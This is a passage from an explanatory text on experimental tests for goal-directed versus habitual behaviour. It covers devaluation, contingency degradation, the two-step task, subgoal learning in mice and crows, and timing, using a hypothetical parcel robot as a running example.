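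Dickinson argues that an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences that doing more of it brings more reward. A rat on an interval schedule hardly experiences this, and neither does an overtrained rat that always presses at the same rate. Nelson's results fit this explanation. His rats formed habits as their pressing became steady, and after long training they responded to devaluation again if he disrupted the routine by changing the schedule or the size of the reward. But extensive training doesn't always produce habits. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats extensively on several actions and rewards, and the rats remained sensitive to devaluation. Dickinson and colleagues have argued that having several actions lets the animal keep experiencing the link between acting and being rewarded. They may be right, but an experimenter still can't infer a habit from the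 number of training sessions alone.

An agent may fail to respond to devaluation for other reasons. It may not know that the outcome has lost its value. Rats that have recently been fed, for example, go on pressing for pellets as if they were hungry unless they have already eaten those pellets on a full stomach. Or the outcome may fall inside a sequence of actions that runs as a unit, where the agent can overlook a change in the outcome's value. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) make this argument in *Habits as action sequences*. They also report that rats' habitual behaviour can become goal-directed again during a long test without rewards, presumably as the sequence breaks up into single actions. A brief test would miss this change.

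The best version of this test gives the parcel robot two outcomes. Suppose it takes parcels to the shelf and letters to a tray, and the observer tells it that nobody wants the parcels any more. If it keeps delivering both, it has failed the test, provided it can understand the message. If it stops altogether, it may just have a rule that any cancellation switches it off. If it leaves the parcels but keeps delivering letters, the value of the parcels probably affects what it does, although a designer could have written a rule for exactly this case.

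### Breaking the link between action and outcome

An outcome can keep its value and still give the system no reason to act, if it comes anyway. Psychologists call the corresponding test contingency degradation, and *Corticostriatal Intrusions* lists it with devaluation among the common tests of goal-directed action. The contingency is usually written

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

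In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, Hammond (1980) solved a problem with measuring how much an outcome depends on an action. A rat can press at any time, so if free rewards came at fixed moments, their independence from its presses would vary with how fast it pressed. Hammond divided the session into one-second intervals and set one probability of water for intervals with a press and another for intervals without one. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0, a rat that presses every second gets three drops a minute on average, and an idle rat gets none. If both are 0.05, both rats average three drops a minute, and ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is zero. Hammond trained 57 rats with this method, and they pressed less when water became just as likely without a press.

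Free water could reduce pressing simply because the rat spends more time drinking and is less thirsty. Comparing two levers controls for this. In 1998 Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press both levers for pellets, then introduced a sucrose solution that arrived about every 30 seconds unless the rat pressed one of the levers, which delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever cut back on the one that delayed the sucrose. Rats that had earned 360 on each treated the two levers alike.

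This test is weaker than devaluation in one respect, because the rat learns about the new arrangement while it is pressing. A stimulus-response system that still learns from reward could therefore adjust too, and only one that has stopped learning must fail. To turn the test into a probe trial, the experimenter would have to show the change separately. For example, the parcel robot could watch from its charging station while a colleague put every parcel on the shelf by hand. If it could use that information, it should stay at the station when its next trip is due.

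A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* points out that most current studies use only one, even though damage to the insular cortex made rats insensitive to devaluation and left their response to contingency degradation intact. An action can therefore depend on whether it causes an outcome without depending on what that outcome is worth, so it makes sense to run both tests before calling an action a habit.

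### The trouble with making habits in people

Everyday human habits are easy to find, but researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce them in the laboratory. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days kept pressing. This result was expected from the work on rats, and for years it was the only published demonstration that extensive training has this effect in people.

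Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five attempts to produce habits by overtraining in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). Two used tasks in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant, one used a task with rewards, and two were attempts to replicate Tricomi's experiment. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to the value of the outcome in any of them. Four laboratories later tried again in a joint, preregistered study, and Eva Pool and colleagues reported in 2022 that the amount of training had no overall effect. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with little emotional stress became more habitual with practice, while highly stressed people were habitual from the start. That would explain the lack of an overall effect, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after the main result had failed, so it needs a separate test.

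Another possibility is that people form habits but suppress them when they have time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught people which key to press for each of several symbols, then changed the correct key for some of them. With unlimited time, people seldom pressed the old key, but those who had practised for four days often did when they had to respond within a few tenths of a second. The experiment changed the correct response rather than devaluing an outcome, so it does not show that the same thing happened in de Wit's experiments, but it does mean that a person who passes a devaluation test without time pressure may still have the habit.

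### Passing devaluation without a plan

Devaluation can also flatter a system, because there is a cheaper way to pass it than planning. In 1993 the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan described what reinforcement-learning researchers call the successor representation. A system that uses it stores, for every state, how often it expects to visit each other state later, with later visits counting for less:

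M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s].

Here s is the starting state, s′ is a possible later state, and γ is the discount factor. The term 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the system is in s′ after t steps and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all t from 0. To find out what a state is worth, the system multiplies the expected visits by the reward R at each place and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′), summed over s′.

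Suppose the parcel robot stores such predictions for each route it can take from the start. With the 10-metre corridor and the discount factor of 0.9 per metre used earlier, M for the shelf is 0.349. A reward of 1 at the shelf gives the corridor the same value. If nobody wants the parcel, R and the corridor's value both drop to 0 without any new trips, so the robot stays at home and passes the devaluation test. Suppose instead that the parcel is still wanted but someone closes the corridor. The stored prediction is still 0.349 because the robot learned it from trips when the corridor was open, so the robot drives to the barrier even if it has information that the corridor is shut.

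A system that stores only the final values would fail in both cases, while a planner with a correct model of the building would pass in both. Together, the two changes show which of the three a system is using.

Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tried this with people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. Participants first learned two sequences of states, in which state 1 led to 3 and then 5, and state 2 led to 4 and then 6. Suppose state 5 paid $10 and state 6 paid $1, so that state 1 was the better place to start. In the next phase, participants began at states 3 and 4, so they could not learn directly about states 1 and 2. For some, the payments at states 5 and 6 were swapped. For others, the payments stayed the same, but state 3 now led to 6 and state 4 to 5. Finally, participants said which starting state they preferred.

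After either change, state 2 is worth $10 and state 1 is worth $1. A planner should switch to state 2 in both cases, while someone who had stored only the values of states 1 and 2 should switch in neither. A participant using the successor representation without discounting has stored a prediction that state 1 leads to one visit to state 5. After the payments change places, this participant correctly values state 1 at 1 × $1 = $1. After the routes change, the participant still values it at 1 × $10 = $10, because they have updated the predictions only for states 3 and 4.

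People changed their preference more after the payments changed than after the routes did. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which they made choices along the way. But people did respond to the new routes, so none of the three pure systems fits the results. Momennejad and colleagues favoured a mixture of stored predictions and planning. People could also produce similar results by mentally replaying the new routes and correcting their stored predictions before the final choice. A simpler explanation is that a new order of events may be harder to learn than a new sum of money, so an experimenter who repeats the test should check that people know the new routes before comparing their choices.

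If a robot passes the devaluation test, that is good evidence that the parcel's value controls its actions. The result is very little evidence about what the robot will do at the barrier, because the closed corridor changes only the route.

### The two-step task and a four-line imitation

Devaluation gives one good measurement per subject, because the first test teaches the subject what is being tested. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) wanted a task that would separate planning from the use of stored values on every trial. In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, 17 people each completed 201 trials of what researchers now call the two-step task. A person first chooses between A and B. Option A leads to state X on 70 per cent of trials and otherwise to state Y, and option B has the reverse odds. In either state, the person chooses again and either gets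 money or does not. The chances of getting money drift slowly, so there is always something to learn.

The informative trials are those on which a choice leads somewhere unlikely. Suppose the person chooses A, ends up in Y, and gets money. A system that only strengthens rewarded actions should choose A again, but a planner should switch to B, because B leads to Y 70 per cent of the time and A only 30 per cent. People's choices showed both tendencies, and Daw and colleagues concluded that people mix the two kinds of control.

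Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan (2015) showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that a fixed strategy can produce the planner's pattern. It needs to remember only where the last trial ended and whether it paid:

- money in X: choose A
- no money in X: choose B
- money in Y: choose B
- no money in Y: choose A

This is a small lookup table. It switches to B after an unlikely trip from A to Y that pays, as a planner would, but it contains no model of where A and B lead. It can also do reasonably well. Suppose X pays on 80 per cent of visits and Y on 20 per cent. The table then reaches X on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of trials and earns money on 57 per cent. A planner that knew the probabilities would always choose A and earn money on 62 per cent, while someone choosing at random would earn money on 50 per cent. Akam and colleagues also described a cleverer strategy that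 infers which of the two states is currently better and has a fixed response for each case.

The problem is greatest for animals, which often need thousands of trials to learn the task and so have time to pick up such a strategy. People usually get instructions and do a few hundred trials, but they can misunderstand the instructions. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that people who received fuller explanations acted almost entirely like planners, and that a planner who misunderstands the task can look like a mixture of planning and habit. So some of the behavior that earlier studies attributed to habit may have come from misunderstanding the task.

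An experimenter can distinguish the four-line table from a planner by swapping the routes, so that A usually leads to Y and B to X, and telling the subject about the swap before the next choice. After money in X, a planner should now choose B, but the table still chooses A. This is another probe trial that changes the route. Without it, the two-step task is a rather poor way to establish planning in a highly trained system.

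### Choosing a procedure

The choice of test depends mostly on whether the outcome is continuous, whether the experimenter can change its value, and whether the system keeps learning during the test.

| Procedure | Suitable systems | What a failure may mean | What can pass without planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the controlled variable | Systems that continuously correct something, such as a person tracking a target or a robot steering | The guess was wrong, the system cannot sense the variable, or the disturbance was too strong to oppose | A thermostat |
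| Outcome devaluation | Animals, people and machines that work for an outcome whose value can change separately | The action is a habit, the system does not know that the value has changed, or it is running a longer sequence | A successor representation, or a rule written for cancelled outcomes |
| Contingency degradation | Systems that can still learn, or can use information about what happens when they do not act | The action does not depend on what it causes, or the system has stopped learning | A stimulus-response system that learns during the test |
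| Change of reward compared with change of route | Systems that reach an outcome through several states and can learn about the later ones separately | Failing only the change of route suggests stored predictions; failing both suggests stored values, or that the system did not learn the changes | A table with entries for both changes |
| Two-step task | People, and animals that can complete many trials | The system repeats rewarded choices, or has misunderstood the task | A four-line table, unless the experimenter also changes the routes |

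## Second step: block the usual means and look for a new sub-goal

Suppose the first step has shown that the robot is working to get parcels onto the shelf. The observer can now close the corridor and see whether the robot goes to the plate. But the robot could go there for many reasons, so the observer should decide in advance what will count as a new sub-goal.

### Four criteria

Pressing the plate counts as a new sub-goal if:

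- it is new in that role, so the robot has never pressed a plate on its way to the shelf before;
- the robot goes to the plate on a probe trial, before a successful delivery could have taught it to;
- the robot chooses this plate over another that is just as close and conspicuous but only opens a cupboard;
- the robot leaves the plate alone when pressing it no longer helps, for example because the corridor is open again.

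Using a new situation rules out a stored routine. The useless plate exposes a robot that drives to any plate it sees, although a robot that guesses will pick the right plate half the time. The chance of guessing right in all five of five different layouts is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. Reopening the corridor exposes a robot that keeps going to the plate out of habit.

The probe has to come early because animals learn routes fast. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave thirsty mice a maze with 63 junctions and one water port. The shortest way to the water required six correct decisions with three options each, which makes 729 possible sequences. The mice learned to reach the water efficiently after about ten drinks. The researchers also found that simple local turning rules, with no memory of the places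 visited, largely explained how the mice explored. An animal can therefore find a detour quickly without having planned it, so the observer should record how directly it went to the detour as well as whether it got there.

Prior knowledge is harder to deal with. The robot cannot plan to use the plate unless it knows what the plate does, but if someone trains it on every part of the detour, it may string the parts together without a plan, which psychologists call chaining. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) describe a demonstration by Robert Epstein and colleagues, who taught pigeons to push a box to a green spot and, in separate sessions, to climb on a fixed box and peck a key that looked like a banana. When the box stood away from the banana and there was no green spot, the pigeons pushed it under the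 banana, climbed up and pecked. Birds that had learned only one of the two skills never solved the problem.

One remedy is to train the useful and the useless step equally. The robot can learn in separate sessions that one plate opens the door and the other opens the cupboard, with the same reward for pressing each. Those rewards then cannot explain a preference for the door plate. However, the open door may itself have become rewarding because the robot has often driven through it, so the last criterion still matters.

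### Blocked paths

Tolman and his colleague Charles Honzik ran the classic blocked-path experiment in 1930. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* describes the layout, in which three alleys of different lengths led from a starting place to food. The shortest and middle alleys merged for the last stretch. The rats learned all three routes and came to prefer the shortest. If a block stood on the shortest alley before the junction, the middle alley was the best alternative. If it stood on the shared stretch, it closed both, and only the longest alley remained open.

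A rat with a fixed order of preferences should try the middle alley whenever the shortest is blocked, but a rat that knows how the alleys join should go straight to the longest when the block is on the stretch shared by the two shorter alleys. Tolman and Honzik reported that most of their rats did this on an elevated maze. The result is evidence against a fixed order of preferences, but much weaker evidence of a new sub-goal, since the rats had already run the longest alley for food. On an open maze, they may also have seen that the block closed both of the other routes. The simulation study repeats the protocol with simulated rats to demonstrate that a network that learns how places connect can plan such routes. Planning could therefore explain what the rats did, but the simulation doesn't show that it is the right explanation.

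*Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* describes a similar choice under threat. Twelve mice explored an arena in which the direct path to a shelter was a dead end and two side paths were open. After about 10 minutes, the experimenters frightened them with sounds and images. The mice took a side path in 82 per cent of 61 trials, and turned towards it as soon as they began to flee, without first running to the dead end. In an arena where the direct path was open, other mice took it 60 per cent of the time. But 10 minutes is long enough for a mouse to learn where each path leads, so these mice too may have been choosing among routes they already knew.

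In 1946, Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish tested whether rats would take a route they had never used. They trained 56 rats to reach food along an elevated runway with several right-angled turns. After five trials, they blocked the usual path and offered eighteen new ones radiating in different directions. About a third of the rats took the path that ended closest to where the food had been, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance.

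However, the only light in the room came from a lamp behind the food, so a rat that headed for the lamp would also have taken roughly the right path. When Wilson and Wilson (2018) gave people the same layout in a virtual environment with no distinctive cue near the goal, the participants did not pick the most direct corridor (*Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*). A meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, found that the original result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcut-taking in this maze.

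Mice later did better in a different setup without a lamp. Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, hid food in one of 100 holes in the floor of a round arena. Mice that always entered from the same place learned to run almost straight to it. When the researchers moved the entrance, the mice went to the spot in the same direction and distance from the new entrance, so they were relying on their own movements and ignoring the pictures on the walls. Other mice learned one food site and then a second. On a probe trial without food, they ran directly from the second site to the first, a route they had never practised.

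That meets two of the criteria, because the mice took a new route and got no food for it. But they had eaten at both sites, so neither site was only a means to something else. The edge of an obstacle is a better candidate for a sub-goal, because it has nothing a mouse wants.

### Obstacle edges

Shamash, Olesen and colleagues (2021), in *Mice learn multi-step routes by memorizing subgoal locations*, frightened mice on a platform where an obstacle blocked the direct way to a shelter. At first, the mice fled towards the shelter and used their senses to get round the obstacle when they reached it. Within twenty minutes, they had memorised where its edges were and ran there first. When the researchers took the obstacle away, many mice still ran first to where an edge had been and then to the shelter. The researchers found the same strategy in mice looking for food.

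The shelter was necessary for this learning. Mice that explored the platform with an obstacle but no shelter did not memorise the edges, and later fled straight to a shelter when there was one. In a simulation, an agent that used the successor representation learned the way round the obstacle even without a shelter, so stored predictions of that kind do not explain the mice's behaviour.

Mice that sometimes ran straight to an edge of the obstacle while exploring, for no obvious reason, were more likely to use that edge later. In *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether these runs caused the learning. They made nerve cells in the right premotor cortex, an area involved in movement, sensitive to light, so that two seconds of laser pulses made a mouse stop and turn left. A camera tracked each mouse for 20 minutes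 on a platform 92 centimetres across, with a 50-centimetre obstacle in the middle. Whenever the mouse ran from the far side towards the left edge, it crossed an invisible line that triggered the laser. It could still see the edge and reach it in other ways, and the interrupted mice explored the obstacle and its edge as much as the others did.

The researchers then removed the obstacle and played a loud crash whenever a mouse entered the area farthest from the shelter. They scored the direction of each escape from 0 (straight to the shelter) to 1 (straight to the missing edge) and counted any score above 0.65 as a run to the edge. They tested eight mice in each condition:

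| What the laser interrupted during exploration | Escapes towards the missing left edge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% of 26 |
| Runs to the left edge | 13% of 23 |
| Runs to the left edge, after the mouse had completed two | 65% of 23 |
| Runs from the left edge to the shelter | 55% of 23 |
| Runs from the threat area, but not from the area beside it | 63% of 19 |

The difference between 42 and 13 per cent is 11 escapes against 3, which would be weak evidence on its own, but the other conditions make it much more convincing. Mice still learned under the same laser when they had already run to the edge twice, or when they could run there from nearby, so the laser had not damaged their memory or made them afraid of the edge. Mice also memorised the edge when the laser stopped them between it and the shelter. They then typically took 29 seconds to reach the shelter instead of 2.5, so the learning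 did not require a quick reward.

The mice ran to the missing edge from places where they had never started such a run, so they had not merely learned to repeat a movement. Across 207 escapes, a mouse's position relative to the obstacle and the shelter predicted whether it would head for an edge, but its distance from the nearest earlier run did not reliably do so. Mice that heard the crash just in front of where the obstacle had stood fled straight to the shelter.

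The edges therefore meet the novelty criterion well, and the mice needed only one or two runs to learn them. They do badly on the last criterion, because the mice kept using them after they had stopped being useful. The obstacle had been gone for 2 to 30 minutes, during which the mice were free to explore. Shamash and colleagues consider whether these escapes were habits that had not yet died out, but point out that even simple reward training usually takes tens of trials, and that a movement habit would not depend on the mouse's position in this way.

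The researchers also compared the mice with simulated agents. An agent that immediately updated its map found the straight route in 94 per cent of runs after the obstacle had gone, whereas agents that learned gradually kept taking the detour. None of the standard agents matched the mice in every condition. To do that, the researchers had to combine a slow learner, which chose the action if it had a good one, with a fast system, perhaps just an instinct to run home, which took over if the slow learner had none. The mice seem to acquire a sub-goal quickly because of where it leads, and then hold on to it much like a habit.

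Some of the mice may not have crossed the gap before the crash, so they may not have known the way was clear. An experimenter could check this by letting every mouse walk through the gap first. *Protocol to Study Spatial Subgoal Learning Using Escape Behavior in Mice* (Shamash and Branco, 2022) gives instructions for repeating the test.

The laser experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about failed tests. The interrupted mice saw the edge and spent as much time near it as the others, but did not learn to use it. An animal may have to act on the means to its goal, and not just see them, before it learns to use them.

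### Tools for fetching tools

New Caledonian crows use sticks to get food in the wild. Getting a stick that is out of reach is a good test of sub-goals because a crow can't eat the stick. Wimpenny and colleagues put food deep inside a tube and gave crows a tool that was too short to reach it. Longer tools lay in other tubes, out of reach of the beak. In the hardest condition, a crow had to use the short tool to get a medium one, the medium one to get a long one, and the long one to get the food.

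Three of the crows had already pulled tools out of tubes with their beaks. All three used one tool to fetch another on their first trials, and one of them, Betty, got the food in all three of her three-tool trials. Three other crows had never pulled out tools. They used one tool to fetch another in only 4 of their first 20 trials, and never got the food when the task needed more than one tool. This looks like the result with the pigeons, although the untrained crows may also have learned to ignore the tubes because they had only ever seen them empty. One of these crows, Barry, began to succeed with more trials, but another, Kenny, never did in 77 more trials.

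The researchers also ran trials without food. A trained crow called Uék still used the short tool to pull out other tools on every trial, and then probed the empty tube with them. The tools had probably become attractive in themselves. As Wimpenny and colleagues note, she may still have been fetching tools to get food when it was present, and she was the only trained crow in that experiment tested without food. An observer who had seen only the trials with food would have had no reason to suspect that the tools themselves attracted her.

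In a second experiment, three crows could see the food and tools more clearly. The deeper the food was, the more often they went for another tool first. But they frequently chose one that was too short, so they were better at judging when they needed another tool than which one they needed. The best example of a new means was unplanned. In two of the first experiment's three-tool trials, a crow called Pierre tried and failed to get a longer tool with the one provided. He left the room, came back with a longer twig, and used it to fetch the longest tool, which he then used to get the food.

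In these experiments, the crows could see the tools and the food as they worked, so they could have solved the problem one move at a time. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) hid each stage from the others with a wooden screen that had three large compartments, so the crow could see into only one at a time. In one task, the first compartment held a stone in a tube, the second held a stick in a tube, and the third held meat on a platform that fell only if the crow dropped a stone on it. The crow looked around for a minute and then received a short stick. It had to use this stick to get the stone, ignore the stick in the second compartment, and take the stone to the platform. In the reverse task, it started with a stone and needed a stick.

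Eleven crows began with the version that required the stone. Four reached the standard of 16 correct trials out of 20 with few errors, and one of these, Saturn, got all 20 right. Four more reached the standard with further practice. The reverse task was harder, and only four of the eleven managed it.

A crow could solve both tasks with the rule "fetch the kind of tool you are not holding". The second experiment ruled this out by mixing in trials in which the crow started with a stone and could take it straight to the meat, while the other compartments held only sticks. The rule would have sent the crow to fetch a stick. Four of eight crows, not including Saturn, reached the standard on the mixed trials, after 25, 26, 39 and 69 trials. These crows left out the intermediate step when they didn't need it, which is close to what the last of the four criteria requires.

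In the third experiment, two different devices held the same kind of tool, and the crow's starting tool could open only one of them. When they started with a stick, the three crows chose correctly in 18, 17 and 16 of 20 trials. But they had already learned that sticks work in tubes and stones work on platforms, and there was only one tube, so the rule "take the stick to the tube" was enough to get the first move right. The corresponding rule for stones would have worked when they started with a stone, yet none reached the standard in 20 trials, and only one reached it within 60. Neither planning nor a matching rule predicts that difference. Gruber and colleagues suggest that handling stones, which these crows do not use as tools in the wild, may have taken up more of their attention.

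Gruber and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they call them conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead with tools. The crows certainly remembered what was in compartments they could not see. But they got meat after every correct trial, so they could have learned during the experiment, and some had several chances to reach the standard. Each crow's first trial with a new arrangement would be better evidence of planning than the number of trials it needed.

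Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, came closer to a probe trial. They taught crows to use a stick in a tube, a stone on a platform and a hook in a dispenser. They then trained the crows on a sequence using only the tube. Each crow saw the tube with food in it, chose one of five objects in another room 5 minutes later, and returned to the tube 10 minutes after that. In the test, the platform or the dispenser replaced the tube for the first time, and the crows chose from the three tools, a ball and a piece of apple. The stick had earned them the most food in the sequence so far, but it was now useless.

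One crow chose correctly in 9 of 10 trials, two in 7 and one in 3. A crow picking at random from the five objects would score 7 or more about once in 1,200 tests. If it ignored the ball and the apple and guessed among the three tools, it would do so about once in 50, so the result doesn't depend on whether those two objects tempted the crows. Platform and dispenser trials alternated, so a crow could have succeeded by switching between stone and hook. Ten trials leave little time to learn such a rule, but a random order would exclude that explanation. Boeckle and colleagues suggest a further control, in which the crow sees someone remove or destroy the device before it chooses. A crow that wants the tool only for that device should then take the apple.

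Nine crows began the training and only four reached the test. Samples of this size are common in research on tool use, and they can show that some crows have an ability but not how widespread it is. Because most of the birds dropped out during training, the four that remained may have been unusually good at learning rules.

### Strings, walkways and cloths

Some impressive solutions need no plan because every move visibly brings the goal closer. A crow on a perch can get meat hanging from a string by repeatedly pulling up a length and standing on it. In *An Investigation into the Cognition behind Spontaneous String Pulling in New Caledonian Crows*, Alex Taylor and colleagues (2010) made it harder for the birds to see the meat rise. Crows that had pulled strings before became less efficient and made more errors. Inexperienced crows either failed or learned by trial and error, but two other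 inexperienced crows did as well as the experienced birds when a mirror let them see the meat. Taylor and colleagues concluded that string-pulling may depend on visual feedback, with the sight of the food coming nearer rewarding each pull. The torpedo is controlled in the same way, and this works for the crow because no step takes it farther from the food.

Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson (2016) excluded feedback of this kind in *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators*. They tested 15 species of jumping spider from the group that includes *Portia*. Each spider started on top of a tower, where it could see two boxes, one containing prey. Water surrounded the base of the tower, and a separate roundabout walkway led from the tower to each box. After climbing down, the spider could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to walk past the start of the wrong walkway to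 reach the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

The wrong walkway corresponds to the useless plate, and the spider has to choose before it gets any sign of success. The earlier rule about horizontal lines could still produce this result. From the tower, a spider could follow the walkway back from the prey with its eyes and then head for the walkway's start. This procedure would find a suitable intermediate target in many new layouts, so it is much more flexible than a chain of reflexes. But detours are part of how these spiders hunt, and natural selection may have supplied the whole procedure. After the spider has looked over the route but before it sets off, an experimenter could move the prey to the other box while the spider watches from the tower. If the spider's choice depends on where the prey is, it should change walkways.

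Human infants face a similar problem when a toy is out of reach on the far end of a cloth. An infant who pulls the cloth just for fun will get the toy by accident. In *Development of Means-End Behavior in Young Infants* (1999), the psychologist Peter Willatts therefore looked at how infants pulled as well as whether they got the toy. An infant who wants the toy should watch it, pull without stopping to play with the cloth, and pick the toy up when it arrives. Willatts found that six-month-olds often seemed to get the toy by accident, while infants of about eight months pulled the cloth to get it.

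The best control is to put the toy beside the cloth, where pulling is useless. The cloth is as attractive as before, so an infant who only likes the cloth should pull it just as often. If she pulls much less, her pulling probably depends on the toy. Even then, she may not have worked out the solution on the spot, because most infants have had blankets to pull at home, and she sees the toy get closer as she pulls, the same feedback the crow gets from the meat.

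### Failing with the goal intact

An animal can want the goal but fail to find a new way to reach it, and so look as mechanical as the iron filings behind James's card. Wolfgang Köhler saw this in a dog that kept pushing against a wire fence with food just on the other side, although the dog could easily have walked round the fence.

In *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, Juszczak and Miller (2016) set mice a similar problem in shallow water. The mice first learned to swim to a platform and climb out. The researchers then put a V-shaped barrier in front of the platform, which was transparent for some mice and striped or opaque for others. In each of the first six trials, the mice with the transparent barrier spent more time up against it than those with the opaque one. All the mice had the same reason to reach the platform, so the difference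 came from how hard it was to turn away from a platform they could see.

Two weeks later, after a day of retraining, all the mice faced the transparent barrier. Those that had learned with a striped or opaque barrier got round the transparent one as quickly as those that had trained with it from the start. They still tended to swim towards the platform at first, but by then they knew how to get round a barrier. If the researchers had tested only untrained mice with the transparent barrier, they could have taken the mice's lack of skill as evidence that they had no goal.

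In another part of the experiment, Juszczak and Miller swapped the starting point and the platform, so that the platform was 56 centimetres from the barrier instead of touching it. On the first trial, 29 of the 34 mice rounded the edge and swam straight to the platform's new position. A fixed sequence of movements would have taken them back along the barrier instead. But most mice kept turning to their usual side, left or right, even though they now started from the opposite end of the tank. The turn looks like a habit, but the mice steered the rest of the swim toward the platform.

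After a failure, the observer should therefore make the problem easier without changing the goal. If the parcel robot stays at the barrier, the observer can check whether the robot can see the plate, can press it, and has learned what it does. The observer can also open the door by hand. If the robot then drives through and delivers the parcel, it still has its goal and can use the other route, so its difficulty is with opening the door.

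## Third step: change the timing the task requires

The robot has to reach a door while it is open, so the observer can keep the route the same and change when things happen along it. The results are harder to interpret than the robot's response to a closed corridor, because "the robot changed its timing" can describe four different things, some of which fixed systems can do easily.

### Four changes in timing

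- Scaling: the system runs the same sequence faster or slower, like a pianist who practises a piece at half speed.
- Correction: the system alters a movement that is already under way, like someone whose elbow gets bumped while she is pouring tea.
- Reordering: the system changes the order of the parts or lets them overlap, like a cook who chops the onions while the water heats.
- Scheduling: the system times an action for an event it expects, like a passenger who leaves home in time for a train.

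Each of these changes in timing has a simple explanation that doesn't involve a goal. A weak battery slows everything a robot does, a spring corrects a movement, a series of signals can put steps in a new order, and a kitchen timer can schedule an action. Timing can also change without any individual changing it, as the timing of the wing muscles did when birds evolved.

### Testing for scaling

In 1975 the psychologist Richard Schmidt proposed that people store a skilled movement as a general motor program. The program fixes the order of the parts and the share of the total time that each part takes, and the person chooses the overall speed on each occasion. This makes a prediction that an observer can check with a stopwatch. If the parts last d₁ to dₙ and the whole sequence lasts T, the share of part i is

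pᵢ = dᵢ / T.

If the system only scales the sequence, each share should stay the same however long the sequence takes, so plotting it against T over many trials should give a flat line.

| Parcel robot's trip | Start to plate | Plate to door | Door to shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 5 s (36%) | 8 s (57%) | 1 s (7%) | 14 s |
| Half speed | 10 s (36%) | 16 s (57%) | 2 s (7%) | 28 s |
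| Two-second wait at the door | 5 s (31%) | 10 s (63%) | 1 s (6%) | 16 s |

The battery could have caused the half-speed trip, but not the trip with the wait, because only one part of that trip became longer.

Donald Gentner (1987) applied this test to typing and to published data on other skills, and found that the shares were usually not strictly constant. That is a problem for Schmidt's theory, but it does not mean that people were adjusting each part to suit a goal, because some parts of a movement take a fixed time. If the robot has to hold the plate down for 1 second, the hold takes 1 second out of 15 at the usual speed (7 per cent) and 1 out of 8 at double speed (13 per cent). The shares change even though the robot only drove faster. *Temporal scaling of human scalp-recorded potentials* found a similar mixture in electrical recordings from people's scalps. In all four tasks, some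 of the signal stretched or shrank with the interval, and some kept a fixed duration.

The test is therefore more conclusive when the shares stay constant over a wide range of speeds, because the observer can then attribute the change in timing to scaling. If the shares vary, the observer still has to find out which part changed and whether the change helped.

### One dial for many intervals

A simple mechanism can scale the timing of a response. In *Flexible timing by temporal scaling of cortical responses*, Wang, Narain and colleagues (2017) trained two monkeys to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds after a flash before acting. The colour of a spot on the screen indicated the interval, and its shape indicated whether to move the eyes or press a button. The four combinations came in random order, and the monkeys adjusted accurately from one trial to the next. When the researchers silenced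 part of the medial frontal cortex with a drug, the monkeys' timing got worse, but their reaction times in another task did not.

Most of the 416 neurons that the researchers recorded in this brain area had complicated patterns of firing, and these patterns stretched when the monkey produced a longer interval. Only 47 had activity that rose in a straight line, as one might expect if the area kept time by building up activity steadily to a threshold. Together, the cells went through much the same series of states each time, at a speed inversely proportional to the interval.

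Wang and colleagues then trained an artificial network on the same kind of task. The network learned to use a constant input as a dial. A stronger input pushed its units closer to their maximum activity, where they respond less to one another, and the whole network slowed down. In a simplified linear version, the time constant is

τ_eff = τ / g,

where τ is the time constant of a single unit and g is the strength of the units' influence on each other. If g falls from 1 to 0.57, everything takes 1.75 times as long. The brain may have a similar dial. According to the review *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing*, neurons that run from the thalamus to the frontal cortex mostly kept up a steady level of activity during the task, and the cue set the level.

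A network of this kind can produce any interval in its range without representing the juice that the monkeys were working for. The monkeys had also practised both intervals at length, so a table listing one speed for each of the two colours would account for their choice. An experimenter could make the test harder by teaching monkeys a scale of colours with the middle left out, then showing them a colour from the gap.

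Other animals show the same stretching. In Alston's singing mouse, cells in the motor cortex stretch or compress their activity with the length of a song that lasts about 10 seconds. In *Stable sequential dynamics in prefrontal cortex represents subjective estimation of time*, rats chose the length of each interval, and the speed of a sequence of cell activity closely followed their choices. Their errors came mostly from sequences that ended too soon. An animal that acts early may therefore still want the reward and know that it has to wait, but have an internal clock that runs fast.

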